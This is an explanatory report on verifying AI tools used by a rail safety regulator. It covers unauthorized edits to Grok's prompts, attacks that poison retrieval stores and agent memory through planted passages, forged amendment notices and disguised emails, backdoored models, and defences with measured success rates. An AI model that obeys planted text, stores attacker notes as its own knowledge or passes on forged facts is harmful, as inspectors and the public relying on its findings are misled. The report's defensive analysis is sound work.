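xAI already had a review process for such changes, but according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, whoever made this one got around it. The company did not name the person. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalls a similar case that February, when an employee's unapproved change made Grok briefly censor sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation.

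After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's instructions on GitHub. It also promised new measures to stop employees from changing them without review, and a team to watch around the clock for bad answers.

The regulator's office can do much of this with ordinary software tools. It can keep the instructions under version control, require a second person to approve each change, and have the server reject any text whose hash doesn't match the approved version. xAI seems to have lacked this last control, since its employees could skip the review. The same controls work for tool descriptions, which the office should lock to the approved version so that a tool's maker can't change them unnoticed.

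An approved instruction can still be a bad one. Grok's instructions were already public in July 2025, when it started calling itself "MechaHitler" and xAI removed a directive from them. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that changes to Grok appeared to have encouraged the toxic content, and that language models do not precisely understand such instructions. Grok's outbursts were public and easy to notice, but nobody would complain about an instruction that made a rail tool slightly too lenient. The office should therefore test every change before using it, for example by asking the tool about old brake faults whose causes the office already knows.

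### How retrieval works

A document store is usually far too large to fit in the context, so software picks out the passages that seem relevant. This technique, retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, typically works like this:

1. The software splits each document into passages.
2. A small model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. When the analyst asks a question, the same model turns the question into numbers.
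4. The software ranks the passages by how close their numbers are to the question's, and keeps the top few.
5. It adds those passages to the context, and the main model writes an answer from them.

None of these steps checks whether a passage is true. An attacker needs a passage that ranks highly for the chosen question and leads the model to the wrong answer. *PoisonedRAG* (2024), which introduced the attack, reported a 90% success rate with five texts planted per question in a store of millions of texts. The size of the store gave little protection because only the top-ranked passages reach the model.

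*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that such attacks work only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among the passages the software selects. If it selects five passages, five planted ones can displace all the correct ones.

### A poisoned store of building standards

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a thesis, reports a recent experiment that comes closer to the regulator's work. The experiment used a store of 850 passages made from the UK government's guidance on building regulations, and 150 questions with checkable answers, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. Of these questions, 93 concern life safety. For each question, the attack added one, three or five passages that looked like official provisions but gave a wrong value.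 The system, which used a DeepSeek model, then answered every question three times.

| Planted passages per question | Answers with the attacker's value in place of the correct one | Answers without the correct value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 37% |
| 3 | 16% | 48% |
| 5 | 24% | 61% |

These success rates are far below 90%, probably because the software gave the model up to 20 passages, usually including the correct ones. But even a single planted passage reached the model every time. With five, most answers lacked the correct value, including some that did not contain the false one.

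False amendment notices worked even better. The thesis describes three invented notices, each announcing that a 2026 amendment had changed one value. One lowered the required height of roof-edge guarding from 1,100 mm to 1,000 mm. All 18 answers repeated the false value as current, but automatic scoring marked many of them correct because they also mentioned the real value as the older rule. For a rail regulator, the equivalent would be a forged service bulletin announcing a new tolerance for slow brakes. Real bulletins change tolerances, so an inspector would have no reason to find an answer that repeated the forged one odd.

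Readers could not have detected the poisoning from the model's tone either. Accuracy was 21.6 percentage points lower with poisoned stores than with clean ones, but the share of answers in firm language, such as "must" or "shall", was only 4.3 points lower.

Experts may not notice planted passages when they read them. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), two doctoral students in medicine looked for poisoned texts among 200. Their average F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect result, was 0.49 when 20 of the texts were poisoned and 0.09 when two were. Two readers are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result does not support relying on staff to find planted passages by skimming the document store.

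### Memory that outlasts the session

Some tools save notes and retrieve them in later sessions. Dash and colleagues describe four ways a tool comes to save a note. It may follow an instruction in text it reads, or a standing instruction to save whatever seems useful. It may also summarise a long session when the context is full, or turn a finished task into a procedure for next time. In each case, text from an outsider can end up in a note that later looks like the tool's own knowledge. The attacker has to succeed only once, whereas an ordinary injection has to be in the context every time. In tests on two agent systems, such attacks succeeded about half the time on average.

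Companies already do this for commercial reasons. Microsoft (2026) found hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. When a user clicks one, the instructions tell the user's AI assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested attacks that arrive by email or calendar invitation. They gave five agent designs the memories of a simulated working week, then sent each one disguised messages in 16 scenarios. In one scenario, an email introduced a new colleague and asked the recipient to copy her in on client proposals. Across four models, the agents stored about 98% of these messages, and about 60% of the attacks later changed what the agent did. *MemPoison* (2026) reports similar corruption rates, 55% to 67%, for ten agents. Notes from tools or other agents did more damage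 than notes based on what the user typed.

Genuine entries already in an agent's memory can offer some protection against planted ones. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that looks up hospital records and shares one memory among all staff. An ordinary user planted notes that redirected questions about one patient to another patient's record. With GPT-4o-mini and an otherwise empty memory, the agent used the wrong record in 62% of trials. When the memory already held six genuine entries, two of them about the same patient, the figure fell to 6.67%.

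The test covered only one pair of patients and one question. It also retrieved notes by similarity of spelling, which favoured genuine notes containing the same patient number. Still, it suggests that a tool is most vulnerable where it has little history, which at the regulator's office would be a newly introduced type of train.

### Limiting what the tool can save

In Torres and colleagues' defence, a model scores each note before the agent saves it, using a checklist that includes the note's source, whether it contains instructions and whether it contradicts other notes. A second screen checks the note when the agent retrieves it. The strictest checklist let through an average of 15% of the poisoned notes with three of the models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that had trouble with the format. Adding the second screen brought the attacks' overall success rate below 12%, or 20%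 with Llama, and the agents remained about as useful as before.

Those are large reductions, but the attackers in the test did not know about the defence, so they did not try to get around it. The defence also relies on a language model to judge hostile text, and the same kind of attack could fool that model. Torres and colleagues added a second judge partly to catch this. Sunil and colleagues scored notes for trustworthiness but found it hard to choose a threshold, because the system could block every note or miss subtle attacks depending on the setting.

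The regulator's office could use a simpler method, because its tool answers questions about reports and has little need to learn. The office could turn automatic memory off, or let the tool propose notes for an analyst to approve. Each note should link to its source document, so that staff can delete the note if the document proves false.

### Checking documents against an approved list

The building-standards thesis also contains the most informative test of document digests. Its filter uses a list of official documents and their digests, and ranks a passage too low to reach the model unless it comes from a listed document with a matching digest. The thesis compares this filter with a citation check, in which a second model withholds the answer unless the cited passages support every sentence. The planted passages in this test made false claims about where a provision applies.

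| Defence | Correct answers to poisoned questions | Poisoned questions refused | Correct answers to other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 0% | 90% |
| Approved list | 86% | 0% | 92% |
| Citation check | 5% | 72% | 15% |
| Both | 19% | 77% | 32% |

The citation check stopped attacks mostly by refusing to answer, so it was less useful than the attack success rate alone would suggest. A supplier that advertises a low attack success rate should also have to state how often its tool refuses and how well it answers ordinary questions.

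The approved list doubled the number of correct answers with no visible drawback, although one variant of the filter reduced accuracy by 32 percentage points on a store with no planted passages. The filter also did not check all the text that the system, LightRAG, stores. When LightRAG adds a document, a language model extracts the main terms and writes short descriptions of how they relate, and these descriptions went unfiltered. With the filter on, 5 of 216 answers still contained the attacker's value, although no planted passage had reached the model.

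A test with a genuine amendment confirmed the leak. The amendment was in the store but not on the approved list, so the filter should have kept it from the model. The system still answered 17 of 20 questions about it correctly, compared with 3 when the amendment was absent from the store. The remedy He recommends is to check documents before the software indexes them, through a process that authenticates and logs each addition. An office that finds a bad document later should also rebuild the index, because deleting the document may leave summaries of it behind.

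A list like this works well for the regulator's manuals and standing orders. Each Monday the office could take a snapshot of the store, compute a digest of every file and investigate any change it cannot explain. This would expose an administrator who had secretly edited last year's reports. It would not help with new incident reports, because the office has to accept those from the companies it regulates.

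### Signed records for incoming documents

A signature from the sender can at least show where a new report came from. C2PA, the format that Atlas uses for its build records, also covers data that people give to AI systems. Under C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, the sender creates a signed record, called a Content Credential, that contains the file's digest. Text and binary datasets have no room for this record inside them, so it goes into a separate file. If a dataset has many files, one record can list them all as "ingredients", each with its own digest.

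An AI system can then give its output a credential that links to the model's own credential and lists the prompt and other inputs. In the rail example, the ranked list of faults could come with a signed record of the exact reports used to produce it, and an inspector could check that nobody had altered those reports since the train operators signed them.

C2PA's guidance also suggests tracing data to the sensor that recorded it. This would be useful for brake-pressure readings because fewer people could change them. The guidance is a specification, though, and reports no tests of how much poisoning it prevents. In the building-standards experiment, a signature check would probably have blocked the same outside documents as the approved list, but only if the system trusted only the government as a signer. If it had accepted any valid signature, the attacker could have signed the planted passages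 and passed the check.

### Separating data from commands

Another approach is to stop the model from obeying text it should only read. A system can tell the model to give its standing instructions priority over retrieved documents, or use another model to remove commands from the documents. Lee, Jang and Choi included both defences in medical tests of 13 models and found that lowering the overall success of attacks did not always lower the rate of severe clinical harm. A rail regulator should likewise count missed dangerous faults separately from minor errors.

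The memory experiment by Torres and colleagues shows where this approach fails. They ran their messages through DataFilter, a model trained to detect prompt injection, and it caught none of them. A general-purpose model asked to look for injections caught 85% of the messages containing direct orders, but only 6% of those containing polite requests or false statements. Even a perfect filter for commands would pass the sentence "the brakes on the third coach were overhauled on 3 March", because it contains no command.

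Telling a model to be cautious about unreliable evidence can make it endorse false answers more often. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested an older Llama model on 100 general-knowledge questions. For each question, they planted one false passage in the collection that the software searched, then gave the model the five top-ranked passages. The model endorsed the false answer 35 times without the instruction to be cautious and 61 times with it.

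A stronger separation limits what the model can do after reading. The rail tool only needs to read reports and produce a list, so the office can deny it permission to send email, edit the store or close a case. An injected command to do any of these would then fail even if the model followed it. The model could still leave a fault off the list, so the office also needs to compare sources.

### Corroboration across independent sources

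Dahal and Xiong tested two defences that compare the retrieved passages with one another. TrustRAG filters out suspicious passages and tries to resolve conflicts among the rest. With one planted passage, it reduced the rate at which the model endorsed false answers from 35% to 11%. KeywordAgg answers from each passage separately and combines the results. When all five passages could be planted, the model endorsed the false answer in 71% of the comparable cases with KeywordAgg and 10% with TrustRAG.

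A vote among passages cannot work if the attacker wrote most of them. A simple detector based on retrieval scores also failed when there were more planted passages, stopping 59 of 60 bad answers when there was one and none when there were five. TrustRAG's better result may not carry over to incident reports, because a model's training data often covers general-knowledge questions but not what happened at a depot last week.

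Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, tested corroboration on research agents that search for their own data. They altered datasets on five topics, including the safety of self-driving cars, and placed them where the agents would find them among real ones. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 49.56% of 450 runs, the agent reported findings from the altered data without caveat, and it flagged the manipulation in 6%. Some agents that had retrieved both the genuine and altered versions of a dataset criticised the genuine one.

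In a second set of runs, the researchers tried two remedies. When they instructed the agent to behave like a rigorous scientist, the attacker still fully succeeded in 16.67% of runs. Adding an audit of each dataset reduced this to zero. The audit had the agent look for papers that cite the dataset, check signs of use such as downloads, search for statistical oddities, compare related datasets and consider that the data might be poisoned. Statistical oddities and disagreement with other datasets were the best predictors of a high-risk rating.

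This is the strongest result of any defence against false content, and any organisation could adopt the procedure. But the agents still used the poisoned data in 40% of the audited runs, so the zero means that they never did so without a caveat or a warning. An attacker who published several datasets that agreed with one another would also be harder to catch than one who altered a single dataset.

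### A signed report that is false

Suppose a maintenance firm sends the regulator a report that it overhauled the brakes on the third coach on 3 March and found no fault, but the fitter was short of time and never did the work. The report still passes every check on the file. The signature is valid and the digest matches, because the firm sent the report and nobody has changed it since, and the report contains no hidden instructions.

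The office can find the problem only by comparing the report with other records.

| Record | Content | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Signed maintenance report | Overhaul on 3 March, no fault | The maintenance firm |
| Train operator's monthly summary | Overhaul on 3 March, no fault | The maintenance firm's report |
| Drivers' reports | Slow brake release on 5, 9 and 12 March | Three drivers |
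| Brake-pressure data | Slow release since February | A recorder on the train |

The operator's summary only repeats the firm's report, so the office should count them as one source, although a tool that counted documents would find two records on each side. Treating copies as independent sources can make an error seem much less likely than it is. If each source had a 5% chance of being wrong, three independent sources would all be wrong about once in 8,000 cases, while three copies of the same report would all be wrong once in 20.

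The office should therefore record who signed each document and where its information came from. The tool should show conflicts to the inspector instead of resolving them. The office should also ask who maintains the recorder. If the same firm maintains it, the brake-pressure data may not be independent, and the drivers' reports become the better evidence.

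## Can an AI-assisted finding be traced and rechecked later?

Suppose the inspector trusts the drivers over the maintenance firm and orders an inspection of the third coach on Monday 16 March. In November the firm challenges the order, and the office has to explain how it reached its finding. By then the office has updated the model twice and added about 35,000 reports to the document store. Rerunning the question would only show the tool's output in November, so the office needs records made in March.

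### Chain of custody in digital forensics

Investigators who examine seized phones and computers have long had the same problem. ISO/IEC 27037, an international standard from 2012, covers how to identify, collect, copy and preserve digital evidence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology gives similar advice in its *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (2006). In outline, investigators work like this:

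1. They identify the devices and files that may matter, and note where each one was.
2. A technician makes an exact copy, using equipment that cannot write to the original.
3. The technician computes a digest of the original and of the copy, and checks that the two match.
4. The original goes into a sealed bag or locked storage, and all further work uses the copy.
5. Everyone who handles either one logs their name, the time and what they did.
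6. Before a new examination or a trial, someone computes the digest again and compares it with the first one.

The digest shows whether the file has changed, and the log narrows down who could have changed it. A gap in the log makes an accusation of tampering harder to refute, though it doesn't prove the accusation.

### Digests in American courts

An American regulator could use digests to prove in federal court that its copies were unaltered. Rule 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since December 2017, lets a qualified person certify in writing that a copy matches the original. The other side must get reasonable notice so that it can dispute the method.

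*How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016) gives the example of a technician in San Diego who copies a suspect's phone, checks the copy by its hash and sends it to an examiner in Atlanta. Both would previously have had to testify, but under the new rule the technician can provide a certificate instead, unless the defence objects in time. The article contrasts this with Chelsea Manning's court-martial in 2013, where the judge would admit a screenshot from an internet archive only if a witness came from San Francisco to Maryland to vouch for it.

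A certified copy can still contain false claims. In another of the article's examples, a text message repeats someone's claim to have seen a shooting. A technician can certify which phones exchanged the message and when, but the defendant can still object to the claim as hearsay. Likewise, a certificate could prove that the office holds the maintenance report it received in March, but not that the fitter did the work.

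The companion Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, such as a log of website visits. Someone must certify that the system "produces an accurate result". Certifying this seems achievable for software that logs digests and times, but much harder for a language model's judgement about brakes.

### Proposed Rule 707

An expert witness who relies on AI must already meet the reliability standards of Rule 702. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, saw a gap in these standards when someone offers AI output without an expert. The witness might have run the system without knowing how it works, and nobody can cross-examine the system. The committee proposed Rule 707 to apply the same standards to such output.

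The proposal has stalled. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the public could comment on it from August 2025 to February 2026. Most commenters thought the first draft's term, "machine-generated" evidence, was too broad. Some saw no problem to solve yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that courts were already seeing such evidence, especially in criminal cases.

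In May 2026 the committee revised the rule instead of advancing it. The new draft covers only artificial intelligence and requires notice to the other side. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that no version could take effect for more than three years.

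Rule 707 is not among the rules released for comment in August, which are listed in U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026). The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

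Even so, the revised draft is a useful guide to what an opponent might ask. It would require sufficient facts or data, reliable methods, and reliable application of those methods to the case. A good record of the tool's run would help show that the facts were sufficient and the methods were reliably applied. The office would also need test results to show that the methods themselves are reliable.

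### What carries over to AI

Weights, instructions, incident reports and answers are all files, so the office can copy, hash and securely store them as a forensic laboratory would. These safeguards only cover a file from the moment the office receives it. For example, the office can use its log to show that nobody changed a driver's report after it arrived at 09:12 on 5 March, but not what happened to the report on the train operator's computers before then. A sender's signature or a contractor's provenance record can extend the history further back, if the office trusts whoever signed it.

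The office also never receives a copy of the commercial model that summarises its bulletins, so it has nothing to seal. It can keep the bulletin it sent, the summary it got back, the model's version name and any attestation report. If the provider withdraws that version, the office won't be able to run it again.

A language model may also give different answers to the same question, unlike an examiner's word search of a copied phone, which finds the same messages every time. The office therefore has to keep the answer as well as everything used to produce it.

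### A record for one brake fault

The record should also include the type of GPU, the software versions, the number format of the weights and how the work was divided among GPUs. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that repeated runs usually gave identical numbers when these stayed the same. Different cards of the same type also gave identical results, so the office doesn't need to keep the original card.

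For the brake fault, the record might look like this. All the entries are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | Number 311, Monday 16 March, 07:40 |
| Model | Digest of the complete model folder: d2f8…3b17 |
| Software | Exact versions of the search program, the program that runs the model, and its mathematical libraries |
| Hardware | One GPU, with its model name; 16-bit weights |
| Settings | Temperature 0; at most 2,000 tokens; one request at a time |
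| Standing instructions | Version 14, digest 60ab…e9c2 |
| Request | "Which types of train have had repeated brake faults in the past ninety days?" |
| Document store | Digest of that morning's snapshot: 1f47…08da |
| Passages in the context | Twelve, in order, each with the digest of its source document; they include the drivers' reports of 5, 9 and 12 March and the maintenance report |
| Saved memory and tool results | None |
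| Output | Full text, digest 95c3…b7f0; second on the list is slow brake release on the third coach |
| Reviewer | The inspector's name, the reports the inspector opened, the decision and the time |

A digest only identifies a file, so the office must also keep a copy of every file in the record. It needs only one copy of the model and of each version of the instructions, however many runs use them.

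The office's software should write the record automatically. If an analyst asked the model which reports it had relied on, its reply would also be generated text and might be wrong. The citations in its answer might be wrong too, so the record should list every passage in the context, including those the answer doesn't cite.

### Chaining the entries

An administrator who wanted to hide the inspector's decision could edit the record afterwards. The office can expose such edits by including the previous entry's digest in each new one:

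digest of entry n = hash(text of entry n, digest of entry n − 1)

Suppose someone changes the third entry below from "inspection ordered" to "no action needed", and the office then recomputes the digests.

| Entry | Content | Digest written at the time | Digest recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tool lists the brake fault | 3fa1…c20b | 3fa1…c20b |
| 2 | The inspector opens the drivers' reports | 81d7…09ee | 81d7…09ee |
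| 3 | The inspector's decision | b46c…7712 | 5e90…d3a8 |
| 4 | The office notifies the train operator | 0c3d…f581 | a7f2…164c |
| 5 | The next Monday's run | e815…2d96 | 49bb…c07e |

The text of entries 4 and 5 is unchanged, but their digests no longer match because each digest depends on the one before it. The first mismatch shows where the edit is.

An administrator with full control of the log could replace all three digests, and the chain would still look consistent. To prevent this, the office should regularly deposit the latest digest somewhere the administrator cannot change it. It could email the digest to the train operators every Monday or submit it to a transparency log. If the office had sent out e815…2d96, nobody could alter entries 1 to 5 without causing a mismatch. An administrator could still rewrite entries made since the last deposit, and no chain can reveal a run that the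 software never recorded.

### Why the same input can give different answers

In November the office loads the March model, gives it the same context and gets a slightly different list. This doesn't necessarily mean someone tampered with the record.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness, but the order in which a GPU adds numbers still affects the rounding. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits would add 4 to 1,000 and round the result back down to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008 and round that up to 1,010. GPUs keep more digits, so the differences are much smaller.

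Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains why the order of additions changes from one run to the next. A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size determines how the GPU splits up long sums. The answer to one request can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

An AI company asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

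Most such differences are harmless, but some change what a tool does. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 188 requests in which a model had to choose a software function to call. For two of the requests, the call changed when the batch changed.

Batching is the main cause of varying answers, but not the only one. Qi and colleagues ran one request at a time on an NVIDIA H100 and still got different answers until they switched off one of NVIDIA's standard software components. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports variation in some models with integer weights even under fixed conditions, because parts of the GPU added numbers in whatever order they finished. The office should test its own setup before it relies on exact repetition.

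### What reproducible answers cost

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the GPU routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a separate speed test, 1,000 requests to a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running models, adopted the approach. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives the approach's overhead in SGLang as about 34%.

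The slowdown can be larger when only a few requests need to be reproducible. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 11 requests together on SGLang. Making one of them reproducible slowed all 11, and the server's output fell from 931 to 415 tokens a second. Single operations can slow down much more. *CoRun* (2026) measured a slowdown of up to 36 times for one kind of matrix multiplication.

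Work in 2026 has mostly tried to avoid rewriting the routines:

- LLM-42 generates text at full speed, then recomputes short stretches in batches of a fixed shape. If a token differs, it goes back to the last matching one and continues from there. More than half of requests needed no such correction, and requests that don't have to be reproducible skip the check.
- BlockLock keeps the size of the batch and the space for each request fixed, so that other users' requests no longer affect the order of addition. With ordinary batching, two runs of the same request gave the same text only 52.59% of the time. With BlockLock they always did.

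In vLLM, another common program for running models, BlockLock increased response time by 5.4% to 6.9%, while the rewritten routines more than doubled it. But in a separate test using different software, one group of requests took 43.5% longer with BlockLock. Qi and colleagues also did not test mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and include many of the largest models.

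The rail regulator can avoid most of these drawbacks because it needs just one list every Monday. It can process one request at a time, which would be far too slow for a busy commercial service.

### Repeating a run on different hardware

ISO/IEC 27037 distinguishes repeatability, getting the same result with the same tools and conditions, from reproducibility, getting it with different ones. BlockLock achieves only repeatability, because its guarantee does not extend to another type of GPU. An office rechecking a finding five years later may be unable to rent the original type.

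Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, fixed the order of addition for each size of problem, so that the outputs of a model's linear layers, which do much of its arithmetic, were identical on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs. Their method was 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than the best earlier one.

Another approach is to use whole numbers, which a computer can add in any order without rounding. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes a program that runs a language model this way. The model's output scores had the same digest on two kinds of processor, ARM and x86-64. An office can't use this method to reproduce an old run that used ordinary arithmetic, so it would have to use the whole-number version from the start.

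An exact match on a rerun gives the office strong evidence that the recorded output came from the recorded inputs and that nobody edited it later. It isn't evidence that the output was right, since a backdoored tool would produce the same wrong output both times.

### Comparing two runs that differ

If the November list doesn't match the one from March, the office can look for the cause in this order:

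1. Compare the digests of the model, instructions and documents. If any input differs, the runs are not comparable.
2. Compare the software versions, hardware and settings.
3. Find the first token where the two answers differ.
4. Look at the scores the model gave to the two competing tokens at that point. A near tie suggests rounding, but a large gap needs another explanation.
5. Feed the March answer back into the model one token at a time, and compare the scores at every position.
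6. Check whether both answers support the same finding.

The first token where two runs differ is a better measure than the total number of matching tokens. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests with and without batching, generating 512 tokens each time. The two versions typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but had almost nothing in common after the first difference. Feeding the old answer back into the model avoids this problem by keeping both runs on the same text.

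Qi and colleagues traced one difference on the H100 to the 280th token, where one candidate's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5, which put another candidate ahead. A gap that small is consistent with rounding, whereas a much larger one would suggest a different model or an edited record. Token-DiFR uses the same comparison to check online providers.

The last step matters most to the inspector. If both lists include the brake fault, differences in wording are unimportant. If only one does, the office should run the question perhaps 20 times, with the temperature above zero, and count how often the fault appears. If it appears in 11 of the 20 runs, the office should look more closely at the documents. Even if it appears in all 20, the tool could be missing it up to about 14% of the time, at the 95% confidence level.

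### Asking a second model

Running the same model again cannot correct an error that it makes every time, so the office might run a different model. As with copied documents, this second check helps less if the two models share errors. If each model misses 5% of real faults and their errors are independent, both miss one real fault in 400. If the second model misses half of the faults that the first one misses, both miss one in 40.

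*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one widely used set of tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even across companies. So two of the best models may not be the most independent pair.

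Using one model to grade another's answer is also risky. Goel, Strüber and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that models acting as judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. The second model should therefore read the documents and make its own list without seeing the first model's list.

These experiments measured ordinary errors. A second model from another developer is more useful against tampering, because it is unlikely to contain a backdoor that the regulator's contractor planted. But both models will read the same document store, so a forged bulletin could mislead them both.

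### Asking a person

A person can get information that isn't in the store by phoning a driver or looking at the brakes. But people tend to follow an answer they have already seen. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had judged to be a match years earlier, and said the pair came from a well-known case of mistaken identification. Four of the five no longer called it a match. The sample is very small, but the experiment is a good reason to have a reviewer record an opinion before seeing the tool's answer.

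Reviewers should also read some reports that the tool didn't flag. If 1% of the unflagged reports describe a fault that the tool missed, a random sample of 50 has about a 39% chance of including at least one. With a new sample of 50 each week, the chance rises to about 87% after four weeks. The reviewer still has to recognise the fault when reading the report.

### After a compromise

Suppose the office discovers on Friday 12 June that someone altered the contractor's model before the office installed it on 2 February. The altered model has produced 19 Monday lists, including the one with the third coach.

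The office should first copy and hash the altered model, so that investigators can study it, and then take it out of use. The run records show which findings it affected. What to search for depends on what was compromised:

| Compromised item | Which runs to find | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Runs with its digest | Models that someone fine-tuned from it |
| Standing instructions | Runs with that version's digest | Other tools that use the same text |
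| Forged document | Runs with its digest among the passages | Summaries in the search index, and saved notes, that drew on it |
| Report that someone deleted | Runs on store snapshots that lack it | Other documents missing from the same snapshots |
| Online service | Runs during the affected period | Reports that reused its summaries |

A deleted report is easy to overlook because no run after the deletion could have used it. The office can find the affected runs only by comparing snapshots of the store. During the 2025 faults in Anthropic's online service, only some requests went to the wrong servers, and a customer whose records did not show which ones would have had to redo all the work from those weeks.

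The office then suspends every affected finding and tells the people who acted on it. If the tool had found no fault on a train, suspending that finding means treating the train as unchecked. The office may need to inspect the most safety-critical trains before it finishes the computer work.

To redo the findings, the office runs a clean model on the document snapshots from the original dates, so that any difference is more likely to come from the model. It first investigates faults that appear only on the new lists, since nobody has looked into them. The office should also run the clean model on the current store, because a fault from February may have become worse by June. It adds the new findings to the log as new entries and leaves the old ones in place, marked as suspended. The three drivers' reports still support the inspection order for the third coach, even though the tool that found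 them was compromised.

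## What do governments and regulators ask organisations to verify?

Few laws require an organisation like the rail regulator's office to make any of these checks. Governments have published plenty of advice on protecting AI systems from tampering, but the binding rules mostly apply to the companies that make the systems, and some of those rules have not yet taken effect.

### The allied supply-chain guidance

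The joint guidance on AI supply chains is advisory, so each organisation decides which measures to adopt. Australia issued it in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026 with New Zealand's NCSC and agencies from Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The revision added sections on quarantining new data and testing a model's performance.

For each part of the supply chain, from data to outside services, the agencies list questions for the organisation to ask itself or its supplier, such as "How do you ensure your model has not been maliciously modified?" They then list measures for that part. Published experiments suggest that these measures vary widely in what they can detect.

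| Measure | What the agencies recommend | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Digests and signatures | Check data, models and software against what the source published | Later changes to a file, but not earlier ones |
| Model registry | List the exact versions that staff have verified, tested and approved, and repeat this for each new version | A swapped file, but not a backdoor in an approved one |
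| Quarantine | Test outside data on an isolated system before letting it into internal ones | Some malware and obvious errors, but automatic screening can miss most poisoned examples |
| Performance tests | Test the model before first use and periodically afterwards | A general loss of ability; backdoored models score about as well as clean ones |
| Refining | Prune, compress or fine-tune a model before using it | Some hidden malware, but not every backdoor |
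| Reproducible builds | Rebuild the model from its components and compare digests | Changes to some converted files, but a repeated training run may not give identical weights |

The office could adopt the first two measures in a few days. The agencies admit that it can be hard to verify how well the newer security tools work, and they advise users to assess each tool themselves.

The agencies also suggest training several models on different data and comparing them, because a poisoned model's output may differ from the rest. The regulator could give half of its old reports to one contractor and half to another, and look closely at any fault that only one model flags. This would make it harder for one dishonest contractor to hide a fault, but it would not help if both contractors started from the same backdoored model. The agencies also concede that the method may be too expensive for low-risk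 uses.

An organisation can make some of this advice binding on its suppliers. The agencies recommend writing security requirements into contracts, including a right to audit the supplier.

*2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with 17 partner bodies, sets out what an inventory of software components should contain. It replaces an American list from 2021. The new list includes a digest for every component and a signature from the inventory's author, so a customer can compare the inventory with the files it received. It also applies to AI software, although the extra fields that AI needs are in a separate G7 list. CISA says the minimum elements create no new requirements, but the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include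 a software inventory in their technical documentation.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a binding rule on poisoning. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose throughout their life. They must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, output or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to two kinds of attack:

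- data poisoning, where someone manipulates the training data
- model poisoning, where someone manipulates a pre-trained component used in training.

The duty falls on the provider, usually the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. An organisation that adapts a general model for a high-risk purpose can become the provider, so a hospital or ministry could have this duty even if it did not train the original model.

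The duty has not started to apply, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed it.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the safe supply of water or electricity | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

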